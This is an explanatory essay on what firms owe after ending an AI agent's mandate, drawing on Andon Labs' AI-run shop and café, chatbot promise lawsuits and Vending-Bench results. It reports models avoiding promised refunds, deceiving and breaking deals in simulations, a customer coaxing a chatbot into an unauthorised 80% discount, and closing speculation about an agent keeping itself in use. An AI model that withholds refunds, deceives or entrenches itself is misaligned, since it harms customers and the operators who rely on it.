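Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired one of the workers, according to TechFeed, which summarises a report by The Decoder. Under the handbook, a worker who was late three times in 30 days without an excuse would get a formal warning, and would be fired for continued lateness. The new worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

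Barmann recounts that the worker asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew its approval, but the worker bought them anyway. Another time, Luna told the worker to "STOP" as the worker was about to leave the shop unattended. The Next Web reports that Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no step to dismiss the worker. Andon Labs said that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

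Someone at the lab eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. A staff member told it the worker had already had warnings, and after further prompting Luna recommended dismissal. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out in August 2026. Luna had advised that a human should have the conversation with the worker, according to Pirate Wires, but in Barmann's account Luna played a larger part in informing the worker and the other staff.

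Andon Labs said this was the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human, but acknowledged that "we had to remind her to act". The case is weak evidence about whether an agent would dismiss someone unprompted, because a person chose the moment, pointed Luna to the rule and pressed the agent after it suggested something milder. It is better evidence of forgetting, because Luna had forgotten both the policy and the earlier warnings before anyone intervened.

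A policy still applies after the agent forgets it. The worker could have kept a copy of the handbook and argued that it promised a formal warning before any dismissal. In California, the lab could have answered that the job was at will and that the worker had received warnings anyway. But the eleven unrecorded occasions would have made the lab's records less convincing, and a colleague whom Luna had disciplined after being late only three times could have complained of unequal treatment.

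The delay could have mattered more in Sweden, where an employer normally can't dismiss someone solely for conduct it has known about for more than two months. The employer could still have relied on recent lateness, and on the older occasions as part of a pattern. But if the worker had become punctual and Luna had found its handbook again three months later, the employer might have lost its grounds. It might then have argued that only Luna had known about the lateness, but it would be strange if a firm could extend the deadline by having software supervise its staff.

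Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. He also worries that agents could be too quick to fire people, because companies increasingly train models to be "more ruthless and follow goals". After the worker had gone, Luna somewhat hastily recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview appointment and may have lacked the qualifications, so its mistake in ending the first job could easily have led to a bad hire.

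### The café in Stockholm

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by another agent, Mona, built on Google's Gemini model. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes how Mona arranged contracts for electricity and internet, obtained permits for food service and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers for daily bread deliveries. Mona advertised for baristas on LinkedIn and Indeed. According to Fortune, it also screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made job offers without human help.

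Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which Brooks notes is frowned upon in Sweden. The café still passed a labour inspection, according to Fortune. This is some evidence that an agent can run a workplace acceptably from day to day, but an inspection of working conditions doesn't test whether the employer could lawfully dismiss the baristas.

Mona was much worse at keeping track of its purchases. It ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson, who works at the lab, blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of the window, she said, Mona "completely forgets" having made it.

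Mona made other mistakes because it was unfamiliar with the café. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

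When Mona noticed a mistaken order, it sometimes sent the supplier an email headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change it. A supplier that has accepted an order doesn't have to agree. It may agree to keep a customer, but it then bears the cost of the confusion. Forgetting an order can be more expensive than placing a mistaken one, because an agent that doesn't remember an order can't ask to cancel it and may place it again.

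By 11 May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 remained of its original budget of over $21,000. Much of the money spent had gone on one-off setup costs. The café was still making no profit in November, when *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the fees for running Mona matched or exceeded the café's revenue. The lab could stop those fees by switching Mona off, but if the baristas have permanent jobs, it would still have to give each of them at least a month's notice.

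The San Francisco shop was struggling too. A September report by the news site SFGATE, cited in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), said the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. It was still open and had human staff when KQED visited for *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a podcast episode of 2 December 2026.

### The company behind the agents

In San Francisco, Andon Labs held the two longest commitments from the start, since it signed the lease and employed the staff. Luna couldn't legally have employed anyone, but the lab did choose to guarantee the workers' pay and to have people check the dismissal. The Next Web is therefore only partly right to credit the employment structure with "doing the safety work". An ordinary business that let an agent recruit would also become the employer, but it might not guarantee pay or have people check dismissals.

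The guarantee also limits what anyone can learn from the shop about the cost of a bad hire. The workers knew that a funded company would pay them even if the shop sold nothing, so they had little reason to resign early, demand a written contract or sue. The employee whom Pirate Wires interviewed called it "the easiest job I've ever had". Andon Labs also benefits from the publicity, as Barmann points out, and most details of the dismissal come from the lab's own account.

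There is no known case of a firm ending an agent's mandate while the people it recruited were still at work, which would be the harder test. The closest case is Luna's change of model. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, and the screen in KQED's December photograph shows the name Claude Fable 5.2. The lab could change the model without signing new employment contracts because the employer stayed the same. But the new model also kept the same manager's role and name. A firm that switched an agent off altogether would have to find someone to take on the role, and that person would inherit whatever the agent had told the staff.

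### The importer's worker at the review

The importer's worker earns $900 a week, or $3,900 a month. Suppose the importer ends the agent's mandate on day 30, wants to end the worker's job on the same day, and has already paid all wages up to then. The table leaves out taxes and holiday pay.

| Terms of the job | What the importer would still owe |
|---|---|
| California, with no promise about how long the job will last | Nothing |
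| California, with a written guarantee of 13 weeks' work | Up to about $10,300, less what the worker earns or could reasonably earn elsewhere |
| Sweden, during a trial period | $1,800 for two weeks' notice |
| Sweden, in a permanent job, with objective grounds | $3,900 for one month's notice |
| Sweden, in a permanent job, without objective grounds | Possibly many months' pay, if the worker challenges the dismissal |

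One sentence in the agent's offer letter could therefore cost a Californian importer more than a lawful dismissal would cost a Swedish one. The importer should read that letter and any handbook before deciding anything. It should also ask the worker what the agent promised, since the agent may have agreed by phone to a pay rise or free Fridays and lost track of it. The worker stands to gain from remembering such promises as more generous than they were, so the importer should check the answer against the agent's logs.

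The business may well decide to keep the worker. Someone will need to fill the storage space, and after ten days in the warehouse the worker may know better than the owner where things are. But a person will have to take over the rota, payroll and leave requests on day 31, and the worker needs to know who that is.

The payroll may not list everyone the agent has recruited. Suppose the agent also offered a job to a second worker on day 28, to start on day 40. The worker accepted and resigned from a job paying $850 a week. If the importer withdraws the offer on day 30 and the worker needs six weeks to find another job, the worker loses $5,100. A court that followed *Grouse* could make the importer pay for that loss, even though the worker never started. The importer should call the worker at once, because the old employer might still let the worker withdraw the resignation.

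## Public statements and promises made by an AI agent

An agent that writes product pages and answers customers can make hundreds of statements a day, many of them to people whose names the importer will never learn. The importer can't contact everyone who read its website on day 22 the way it can telephone a worker whose job offer it wants to withdraw.

Some of these statements become contracts when a customer accepts them. Courts may enforce others because a customer relied on them, or make the importer pay if they were false. Many have no legal force, but the importer can still lose business by breaking them.

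### Offers and an 80% discount

A statement is an offer if a reasonable reader would think the importer is ready to be bound as soon as the reader accepts. Only someone the importer made the offer to can accept it. If the agent emails a customer that the oak table is hers for $600 until Friday, she can hold the importer to that price by accepting in time. The importer can withdraw the offer only if the withdrawal reaches her before she accepts. After she accepts, a correction is only a request to change the contract, and the contract lasts as long as its terms provide.

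Most advertisements and price lists aren't offers, since a shop with three tables can't mean to sell one to everyone who reads its advertisement. Courts generally treat the customer's order as the offer, which the shop may accept or refuse. A chatbot's statements are harder to classify because it can agree on specific terms with one customer.

In February 2026 the owner of a small British business asked on Reddit for legal advice about a discount its chatbot had given a customer. Hinojosa recounts in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the customer spent about an hour persuading the chatbot to grant the discount and then to keep raising it. The discount started at 25% and reached 80%, and the order came to £8,000, according to dev.ua. The chatbot had no authority to give discounts, and the code it generated didn't work in the shop's ordering system. The customer paid a deposit anyway and typed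 the code into the order comments.

If £8,000 was the full price, the discount would have cost the shop £6,400. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code was invalid. The customer threatened to sue, but there is no report of a ruling, and the only account of the dispute is the owner's.

The owner could argue that the order was an offer that the shop never accepted. The customer could reply that the chatbot made the offer and the customer accepted it by ordering, but would then need to show that the chatbot had apparent authority. Hinojosa thinks customers can generally trust an official service channel, because they have no way to check what a chatbot is allowed to promise, but concedes that this customer's behaviour makes the case easier. Someone who has to push for an hour, and sees the discount more than triple, has good reason to doubt that the owner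 would agree.

The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a theory that would suit the customer better. A scholar named Oliver argues that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is making an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. Courts would then not have to work out what the program intended or believed. Taken literally, the theory would also bind a car dealer whose chatbot accepted a user's offer of $1 for a new Chevrolet and called the deal legally binding. Article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law would not bind the dealer, because the user must have known that the dealer didn't expect to sell a car for a dollar.

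### Promises that someone relies on

A promise usually isn't a contract if the other side gives nothing in return. Suppose the importer's agent promises to hold a sofa for a customer at $900 until she moves house in June, and asks for no deposit. She turns down a similar sofa elsewhere for $950. In May the importer raises its price to $1,200, and by then the other sofa is no longer available.

In the United States, she could use a rule called promissory estoppel. She would have to show that the importer made a clear promise, that it should have expected her to act on the promise, that she did act on it, and that only enforcement would avoid injustice. The pharmacist in *Grouse* recovered his losses under this rule. A court can limit the award to what she lost by relying on the promise, so she might get the $250 difference between the sofa she turned down and the new price, rather than the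 $300 she would have saved if the importer had kept its word.

Only someone who acted on the promise can use the rule. If the importer had written to her before she turned down the other sofa, she would have had no claim. A later message wouldn't undo her loss, but it would stop her from adding to her claim by relying further on the promise.

English courts normally allow promissory estoppel only as a defence. If the agent told a customer paying by instalments that he could skip June and July, the importer couldn't repossess his furniture over those missed payments. But it could usually insist on regular payments again after reasonable notice, so a correction does eventually end the promise in that situation.

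### A wrong answer about bereavement fares

A business can also be liable for a false statement that promises nothing. The best-known example involving a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction six days after the first booking. The following February, an employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot,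 but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. Air Canada also objected that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

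The ground of liability was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. It calculated the damages as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. (The two ticket prices it lists add up to $10 more than its own total, so Moffatt seems to have lost $10 to a slip in the arithmetic.)

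Damages for misrepresentation should put people where they would have been without the false statement, which isn't always where they would have been if it had been true. Moffatt said they would not have flown last-minute without the promised discount, but the award had the same effect as honouring the chatbot's answer. Hedley (2024), in an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

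Updating the chatbot could protect Air Canada only against customers who had not yet bought tickets. Moffatt had bought tickets three months before the airline admitted the error, and in British Columbia a customer in that position can usually sue within two years of discovering the loss.

### Rulings in Hangzhou and Munich

China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in December 2025 on a more extravagant statement. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) summarises the case. A man asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it insisted that it was right, said it would pay RMB 100,000 if it was wrong, and suggested that he take his claim to the same court. He sued the developer for RMB 9,999 and lost, and neither side appealed.

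The court held that the chatbot couldn't make a binding promise because Chinese law doesn't recognise AI as a person. It also found that the promise wasn't the developer's. According to Sixth Tone, the developer had not authorised the system to express the developer's intentions, and there was no evidence that it had used the software to convey an offer of compensation. The court also thought the man couldn't reasonably rely on such a statement because these systems are so unpredictable. It required proof of fault for the false information and found none, since the developer had displayed clear warnings and used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy.

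The importer would find it hard to use this ruling against its own customers. The developer in Hangzhou offered a service that answers questions on any subject, which did not include paying compensation for errors. The importer gave its agent the job of selling furniture, and it is ordinary for a furniture seller to promise repairs. A customer who reads such a promise on the seller's own product page has much better reason to rely on it.

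Warnings helped the developer in Hangzhou, but a similar argument failed in Munich. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes a ruling of 9 June 2026 in which the Munich Regional Court held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources did. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected its argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources.

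The publishers had not relied on anything Google wrote, so people who never relied on the agent's statements might also have a claim against the importer. If its agent posted that a rival sold stolen furniture, the rival could sue without having been a customer. Deleting the post would limit further harm but wouldn't remove liability for harm already done.

### Keeping a promise that may not bind

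In 2026 Zach Giacomelli decided to sell his BMW X3 back to the Toronto dealership where he had bought it. The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* recounts that he negotiated by text with "Quinn", who offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on the car. A salesperson then called to say that Quinn was a chatbot, the offer was a mistake and the dealership would pay C$20,000 at most. Because of an employee's miscommunication, the chatbot had mistaken the amount Giacomelli owed for the price the dealership was willing to pay.

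Giacomelli had asked for slightly more instead of accepting the offer. Under ordinary contract law, a counteroffer normally ends the original offer, so the dealership could fairly argue that it owed him nothing. A lawyer CBC News consulted thought he could still reasonably believe they had a deal, because the chatbot had arranged a meeting and written "let's lock it in today at 3:30". No court had to decide, because the dealership reinstated the full offer after CBC News contacted it. It did so to "do right" by him, at an extra cost of about C$7,160.

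The dealership may well have thought that the publicity would cost it more than paying. The importer could face the same choice over any statement that customers remember, including vague ones that no court would enforce, such as a post saying it will "always look after" its customers. That promise has no expiry date, and formally withdrawing it might draw attention to it.

### Refunds in a simulated vending business

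A person's promise is usually some evidence that they will keep it, but Andon Labs, the company behind the San Francisco shop, has found that this isn't always true of AI agents. In its Vending-Bench test, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the model is told to maximise its bank balance at the end of that year. Suppliers may cheat the model or go out of business, and deliveries may arrive late.

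In the lab's February 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2, according to TechRadar. The Claude figure is an average of five runs, according to Futurism. Inc. reports that the model offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then reconsidered and decided not to pay it. Claude World, quoting the lab's post, reports that "refund avoidance" saved hundreds of dollars over the year. Even $400 would be only 5% of the final balance, a fairly small gain from breaking promises to customers. An owner who looked only at the balance would have counted the unpaid refunds as profit.

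Later models have varied widely. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports less price-fixing than before, none of the earlier deception, and lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published less than two weeks later, calls the next model a step back towards the old behaviour. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, in a test with competing businesses, Claude Opus 5 paid its customers a total of $8.54 over six runs while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655.

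The models also broke agreements with each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke eleven, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and another competitor, Kimi K3, broke one. These breaches are weaker evidence of untrustworthiness than the refunds, because some of the agreements were to keep prices up, and customers are better off when sellers break those.

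The customers were simulated, and a model told to maximise money may treat refunds as a cost. But businesses do give agents financial targets, and TechRadar reports that the agent in Anthropic's real office shop also promised refunds it never processed. An importer can check for this fairly easily by comparing the refunds promised in the agent's messages with the payments from its account. The importer owes any refund the agent validly promised, whether or not the agent meant to pay.

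The agent's reliability matters less for promises that come due after it is gone. If a customer's sofa breaks in the third year, the customer depends on the importer to repair it, and the importer can do so even if the agent would not have.

### The importer's three-year repair promise

Suppose the importer decides on day 30 that the promise of free repairs is too generous. Each customer's position depends on what they saw and when.

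| Customer | Likely claim to free repairs |
|---|---|
| Read the promise and bought on day 25 | Yes, until about day 1,120 |
| Read the promise on day 29 and ordered on day 32, after the importer had deleted it without telling anyone | Uncertain |
| Ordered on day 32, after a clear notice that the promise had ended | No |
| Ordered on day 40 from a page that still carried the promise | Yes, until about day 1,135 |

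Changing the website doesn't affect the customer who bought on day 25, though the importer could offer to buy that customer out. A customer who bought that day without seeing the promise is in a weaker position, because American courts disagree about whether a buyer must have relied on a seller's warranty.

The customer who ordered on day 32 could argue that a public promise stands until the importer withdraws it just as publicly. The importer would answer that the order was a new transaction on the terms the website showed at the time. A notice at the checkout would avoid the argument at almost no cost.

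The order on day 40 is the more likely accident, because the agent may have copied the promise into product descriptions, advertisements and its stock answers to customers, and someone has to find every copy. *Moffatt* suggests that correcting one page wouldn't protect the importer if its chatbot kept repeating the promise.

Suppose the importer sold 50 pieces of furniture under the promise by day 30, that one in ten will need a repair, and that a repair costs $120. Repairs for those customers will cost about $600 over three years. If nobody removes the promise and the importer sells another 200 pieces before the next review, repairs will cost another $2,400. Withdrawing the promise promptly would therefore save four times as much as escaping the promises already made.

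To keep those promises without the agent, the importer needs a copy of the original wording and a list of everyone who bought under it. It should save both before switching the agent off. Otherwise, in two years, it may have to take a customer's word for what the promise covered.

The importer might also choose to repair a sofa for the customer who ordered on day 32, even if that customer has no legal claim. Refusing would save $120, but if the refusal led to a bad review that put off one buyer, the importer would lose the $300 it makes on a typical sale, for a net loss of $180.

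### Whether the owner is morally bound

On day 30, the importer's owner might read about the free repairs for the first time and feel no duty to provide them, whatever a court would decide. Promising means choosing to take on a duty, and the owner never made that choice. If a stranger had forged the owner's name on the promise, the owner would have no duty to honour it. The case against a duty is arguably stronger with an AI agent than with a human employee, because an employee at least gives their own word. If software can't give its word, perhaps nobody promised the repairs.

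But the forger acts without the victim's help, whereas the owner chose the agent, put it in charge of sales and let it publish under the firm's name. The owner didn't choose this particular promise, but did let the agent make promises for the firm. Heaton cites security writer Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, who argue that a company would be liable for mistakes by human writers it had hired, and shouldn't escape liability by using AI instead. Their argument is about legal liability, but it applies equally well to moral responsibility. Unlike the customers, the owner could have tested the agent or checked its posts.

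The main reason to hold the owner to the agent's promise is that the owner invited customers to trust what the agent told them, and they arranged their purchases accordingly. The owner has also taken the customers' money, and some of them may have paid more because of the promise, but that benefit doesn't by itself create a duty to perform. Someone whose neighbour paints their fence uninvited gains from the work without owing a wage. If benefit were the only reason, the owner could also settle the matter by refunding the extra money.

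That reason applies only to people who trusted the agent in good faith, and the customer who talked a chatbot up to 80% can hardly claim to have done so. The reason is also weaker the further a promise is from the agent's job. If the importer's agent had offered to pay for a customer's wedding, the owner would owe the customer an apology and perhaps any lost deposit, but would not have to pay for the wedding.

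If a furniture store's AI agent promises customers free repairs, the owner should provide them, because repairs are closely related to selling furniture. An owner who can't afford the repairs might offer a full refund to customers who return their sofas, but a customer who has already given away their old sofa could fairly refuse.

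## How existing obligations change the decision to end a mandate

The furniture importer must meet its existing obligations whether it renews or ends the AI agent's mandate. They should affect that decision only to the extent that they would cost the importer more without the agent.

### A decision rule

Let C be the value of renewing the mandate, and let A be the value of ending it before counting the obligations the agent leaves behind. E is the exit cost, which the importer pays to get out of an obligation. H is the handover cost of keeping it without the agent. An importer that ends the mandate can choose between these two costs and will prefer the smaller, written min(E, H). So it should end the mandate if

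A − min(E, H) > C

Suppose the agent keeps buying sofas that sell slowly, and the importer expects to lose $10,000 over the next year if it renews the mandate. If it ends it, the importer expects to break even apart from the storage contract. Leaving that contract would cost $16,000, the rent for the four months the owner needs to find a new tenant. In the rule's terms, C is −$10,000, A is 0 and E is $16,000.

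| Handover cost | Result of renewing | Result of ending | Choice that loses less |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | −$10,000 | −$16,000, by leaving the storage contract | Renewing |
| $5,000 | −$10,000 | −$5,000, by keeping the space and running it without the agent | Ending |

The storage contract is the same in both rows, but the handover might cost $20,000 if only the agent knows what it has promised to whom and where the stock is, and $5,000 if a new manager could learn the job from good records in a week or two. With good records, the importer is committed to the warehouse but not to the agent that rented it, so it can end the mandate and still store its sofas there.

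The example assumes that the space is worth its rent of $4,000 a month. If it is worth only $3,250, the importer loses $9,000 over the year by keeping it, with or without the agent. Leaving for $16,000 then costs only $7,000 more than staying, so the importer should use $7,000 as E, which reverses the result in the first row of the table. If the space is worth only $2,500 a month, keeping it loses $18,000, so the importer should leave the contract even if it renews the agent, and the contract should not affect the decision about the agent.

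If there are several obligations, the importer should add up the smaller cost for each. For the repair promise, that is probably the handover cost, since somebody could take over the repairs for very little. If one new manager would take over the storage, the worker and the repairs, the importer should count that manager's cost once.

### Estimating the handover cost

The importer will find H harder to estimate than E, partly because much of the information comes from the agent. People tend to report generously on their own work. *The Manipulation of Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Creation of Commitment* (Schwenk, 1985) cites a study of letters to shareholders in which managers were three times as likely to credit themselves with the company's good fortune as to make any other claim about causes. An AI agent that writes its own review report in the usual style of business reports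 may similarly credit itself with good results.

Running the warehouse for a day without the agent is an easy way to test how hard a handover would be. When the San Francisco shop's agent went offline, the employee on duty lacked only permission to take a payment, which the owner could have given in one sentence. Some handover problems that look large will turn out to be as easy to fix.

The importer can also reduce H by preparing. Suppose H is $20,000 on day 30, so the rule favours renewing. If the agent's losses are spread evenly over the year, one more month costs about $833. The importer could renew for that month only, have the agent write down where everything is, and check the notes with the suppliers and the worker. If this reduces H to $5,000, the importer can end the mandate on day 60 at a total cost of about $5,833 plus the staff's time. That is better than either result in the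 first row of the table, provided the agent makes no new long commitments in the meantime.

### Exit cost and sunk cost

A business that keeps an agent because of an old contract can look as if it is spending more money to justify what it has already spent. Gely (1998), in *Of Sinking and Escalating*, defines sunk costs as costs that a decision-maker has already incurred and can't recover by the time of the next decision. If the importer spent $9,000 on setting up the agent, that money is gone whether or not the importer renews, so the rule leaves it out.

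The $16,000 exit cost also results from a past decision, but the importer should count it because it will be due only if the importer leaves the contract.

An unpaid bill can be as irrelevant to the decision as a paid one. If the importer owes a courier $2,000 on day 45 for deliveries already made, it will pay that sum whatever it decides about the agent, so it should leave the bill out of the comparison.

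Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, showed how easily people let past spending influence them. They asked students to imagine running a company with a $10 million project to build a plane that radar couldn't detect. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling one that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money to finish their own plane.

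A separate group of 60 read that the company had not started work on a plane, and that an employee had suggested spending $1 million on such a plane against the same rival. Only 10 agreed. Arkes and Blumer wondered whether a $1 million plane had simply sounded inferior, so they raised the figure to $10 million for another 60 students, and again 10 agreed.

Part of the difference could still be sensible, because only the first group could get a $10 million plane by spending another $1 million. Past spending can make finishing a better bargain. A better product was already on sale, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

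An experiment at a university theatre avoids this problem. Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned season-ticket buyers to pay the full price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. All the buyers could see the same plays. Those who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets for the first five plays, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discounted groups. The sample was only 54 people, and the groups no longer differed significantly in the second half of the season.

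Later evidence suggests that many people avoid the error. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to exchange it for a plainly better one. Most accepted, but 23% kept the worse ticket.

### Whether the person who chose the agent should review it

The owner who chose the agent may find it especially hard to end its mandate. Barry Staw tested a similar situation in the 1976 experiment that gave researchers the term "escalation of commitment". Participants played a financial executive at a company with two product programmes. Some gave $10 million to one programme, saw five years of results, and then divided another $20 million between the two. Others made only the second decision, after learning that somebody else had made the first. Staw found that people gave far more to a failing programme if they had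 chosen it themselves.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish translation of Staw's case to 365 people. Participants put more money into the programme that was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. An importer might still ask someone other than the owner to review the agent, since this takes little effort, but the evidence that it would help is mixed.

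The importer might also give the review to another AI model. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) ran Staw's case on o4-mini, an OpenAI model. When the model's own first choice of division had failed, it gave that division an average of only $4.65 million of the $20 million. It gave slightly more, $5.18 million, when a predecessor had made the failed choice, whereas Staw's participants gave more when the failed choice was their own.

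The model did much worse when it worked with another copy of itself. Barkett and colleagues ran 500 trials in which two copies exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. Pairs who were told they were equals escalated in 99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised. In another 2,000 trials, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for over 20 years, and it gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

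The executive in that last test also had stock options tied to the division, a child's tuition to pay and a divorce under way. Putting money into the division might have served the executive's own interests, so the result isn't clear evidence of a sunk cost error. The model is also old by the standards of late 2026. But the results for pairs are a reason to be careful about letting an agent and its AI manager review the agent's mandate together.

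Even a single model may give bad advice if the prompt draws attention to past spending. *CogBias* (2026) cites research by Malberg and colleagues in which language models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, although expected values favoured stopping. An importer that asks a model for advice could leave the $9,000 setup cost out of the prompt.

### How obligations build up

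A single storage contract eventually expires. Suppose instead that the agent signs a new twelve-month contract every month, for things such as software, deliveries and storage, and that each contract costs $1,000 a month.

| Contracts signed so far | Total still to pay just after the latest signing |
|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 |
| 2 | $23,000 |
| 3 | $33,000 |
| 6 | $57,000 |
| 12 | $78,000 |
| 13 or more | $78,000 |

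Once twelve contracts overlap, the newest has twelve payments left, the next newest eleven, and so on down to one. That makes 78 payments of $1,000 each, so the importer owes $78,000. From then on, an old contract expires each month as a new one begins, and the total returns to $78,000 after every signing. The total is lowest just before the next signing, when the importer still owes $66,000, so it has payments outstanding whenever a review takes place.

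The importer could have bought the same things under one contract at $12,000 a month, renewed once a year. It would owe $144,000 just after signing and $12,000 just before the last payment, and the monthly figures would again average $78,000. But once a year it would owe nothing and could close the business or change direction without paying anyone, whereas with staggered contracts it always owes something.

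Leaving the contracts could cost the importer less than the $78,000. If each supplier could find another customer within four months, leaving all twelve would cost about $42,000, which accounts for some contracts having fewer than four payments left. The importer may also have no reason to leave if it wants what it is buying.

The build-up of contracts can still keep a poor agent in place. Suppose each contract would take $500 of work to hand over, and the agent loses the importer $5,000 a year compared with ending its mandate. After the first contract, the rule favours ending the mandate, because the importer would pay $500 to avoid losing $5,000. After twelve contracts, the handover costs $6,000, so renewing loses less. Renewing is then the right decision, even though the agent hasn't improved. The importer's mistake was renewing at earlier reviews, when the handover would have cost less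 than keeping the agent.

The importer can forbid new contracts without ending the mandate. If it does, the total falls to $36,000 after four months and to zero after twelve.

### Managers who make themselves hard to replace

Economists have studied people who build up such commitments on purpose. In the model that Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, describe, a company manager invests shareholders' money in a business that the manager runs better than any likely replacement would. The company can't recover the money by selling what it bought. Before the manager's pay, the company is worth

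a × B(I) − p × I

Here, I is the amount of investment, p is the cost of each unit, a is the ability of whoever is in charge, and B(I) is the profit that each unit of ability produces. More investment raises B(I), but by less and less. The best amount for the company is the one at which another unit would add exactly p to profits.

The board negotiates the manager's pay only after the money is spent. It ignores the sunk cost of the investment and compares profits under the manager with profits under a replacement. The difference in profits is the gap in ability multiplied by B(I), so it grows with every investment. A larger difference lets the manager demand more pay, or more freedom to run the company as they like. The manager therefore invests more than is best for the company.

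An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose B(I) is twice the square root of I, p is 1, the manager's ability is 10, and the replacement's is 8. The manager owns 20% of the shares and can demand half the difference in profits as pay. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| | Best investment for the company | Investment the manager prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | 100 | 196 |
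| Company's value under the manager, before pay | 100 | 84 |
| Company's value under a replacement, before pay | 60 | 28 |
| Manager's pay | 20 | 28 |
| Value left for all shareholders | 80 | 56 |

Counting both pay and shares, the manager gains $3,200 by overinvesting, while the other shareholders lose $19,200. Once the money is spent, the manager is worth $56,000 more to the company than a replacement. The board is therefore right to keep the manager and is not committing the sunk cost error, even though it would have been right to stop the investment.

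In Shleifer and Vishny's account, an investment protects a manager only if it is both hard to reverse and worth more under that manager. This fits the decision rule, because min(E, H) is large only when both E and H are large. The storage contract is hard to leave, but any competent manager could use the space, so the contract doesn't protect the manager who signed it. Shleifer and Vishny consider hiring a weak way for managers to protect themselves, since a replacement can easily fire the new workers, though firing is harder in Sweden than in California.

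They expect managers to prefer unwritten understandings to written contracts, because a company keeps the benefit of a written contract after the manager leaves but may lose an understanding that rests on the manager's reputation. Their example is the director Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. The importer could face a smaller version of this problem if a supplier gives it priority only because of an informal arrangement with the agent. Putting the arrangement in writing would reduce H, though it might also turn a favour into an obligation.

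### An agent with no such plan

The agent has no salary to raise, so it lacks the motive in Shleifer and Vishny's model. It might have a different motive if training had given it a goal it could pursue only by staying in use. But the mistakes of the agents in San Francisco and Stockholm looked more like forgetfulness and poor judgment than attempts to keep their positions.

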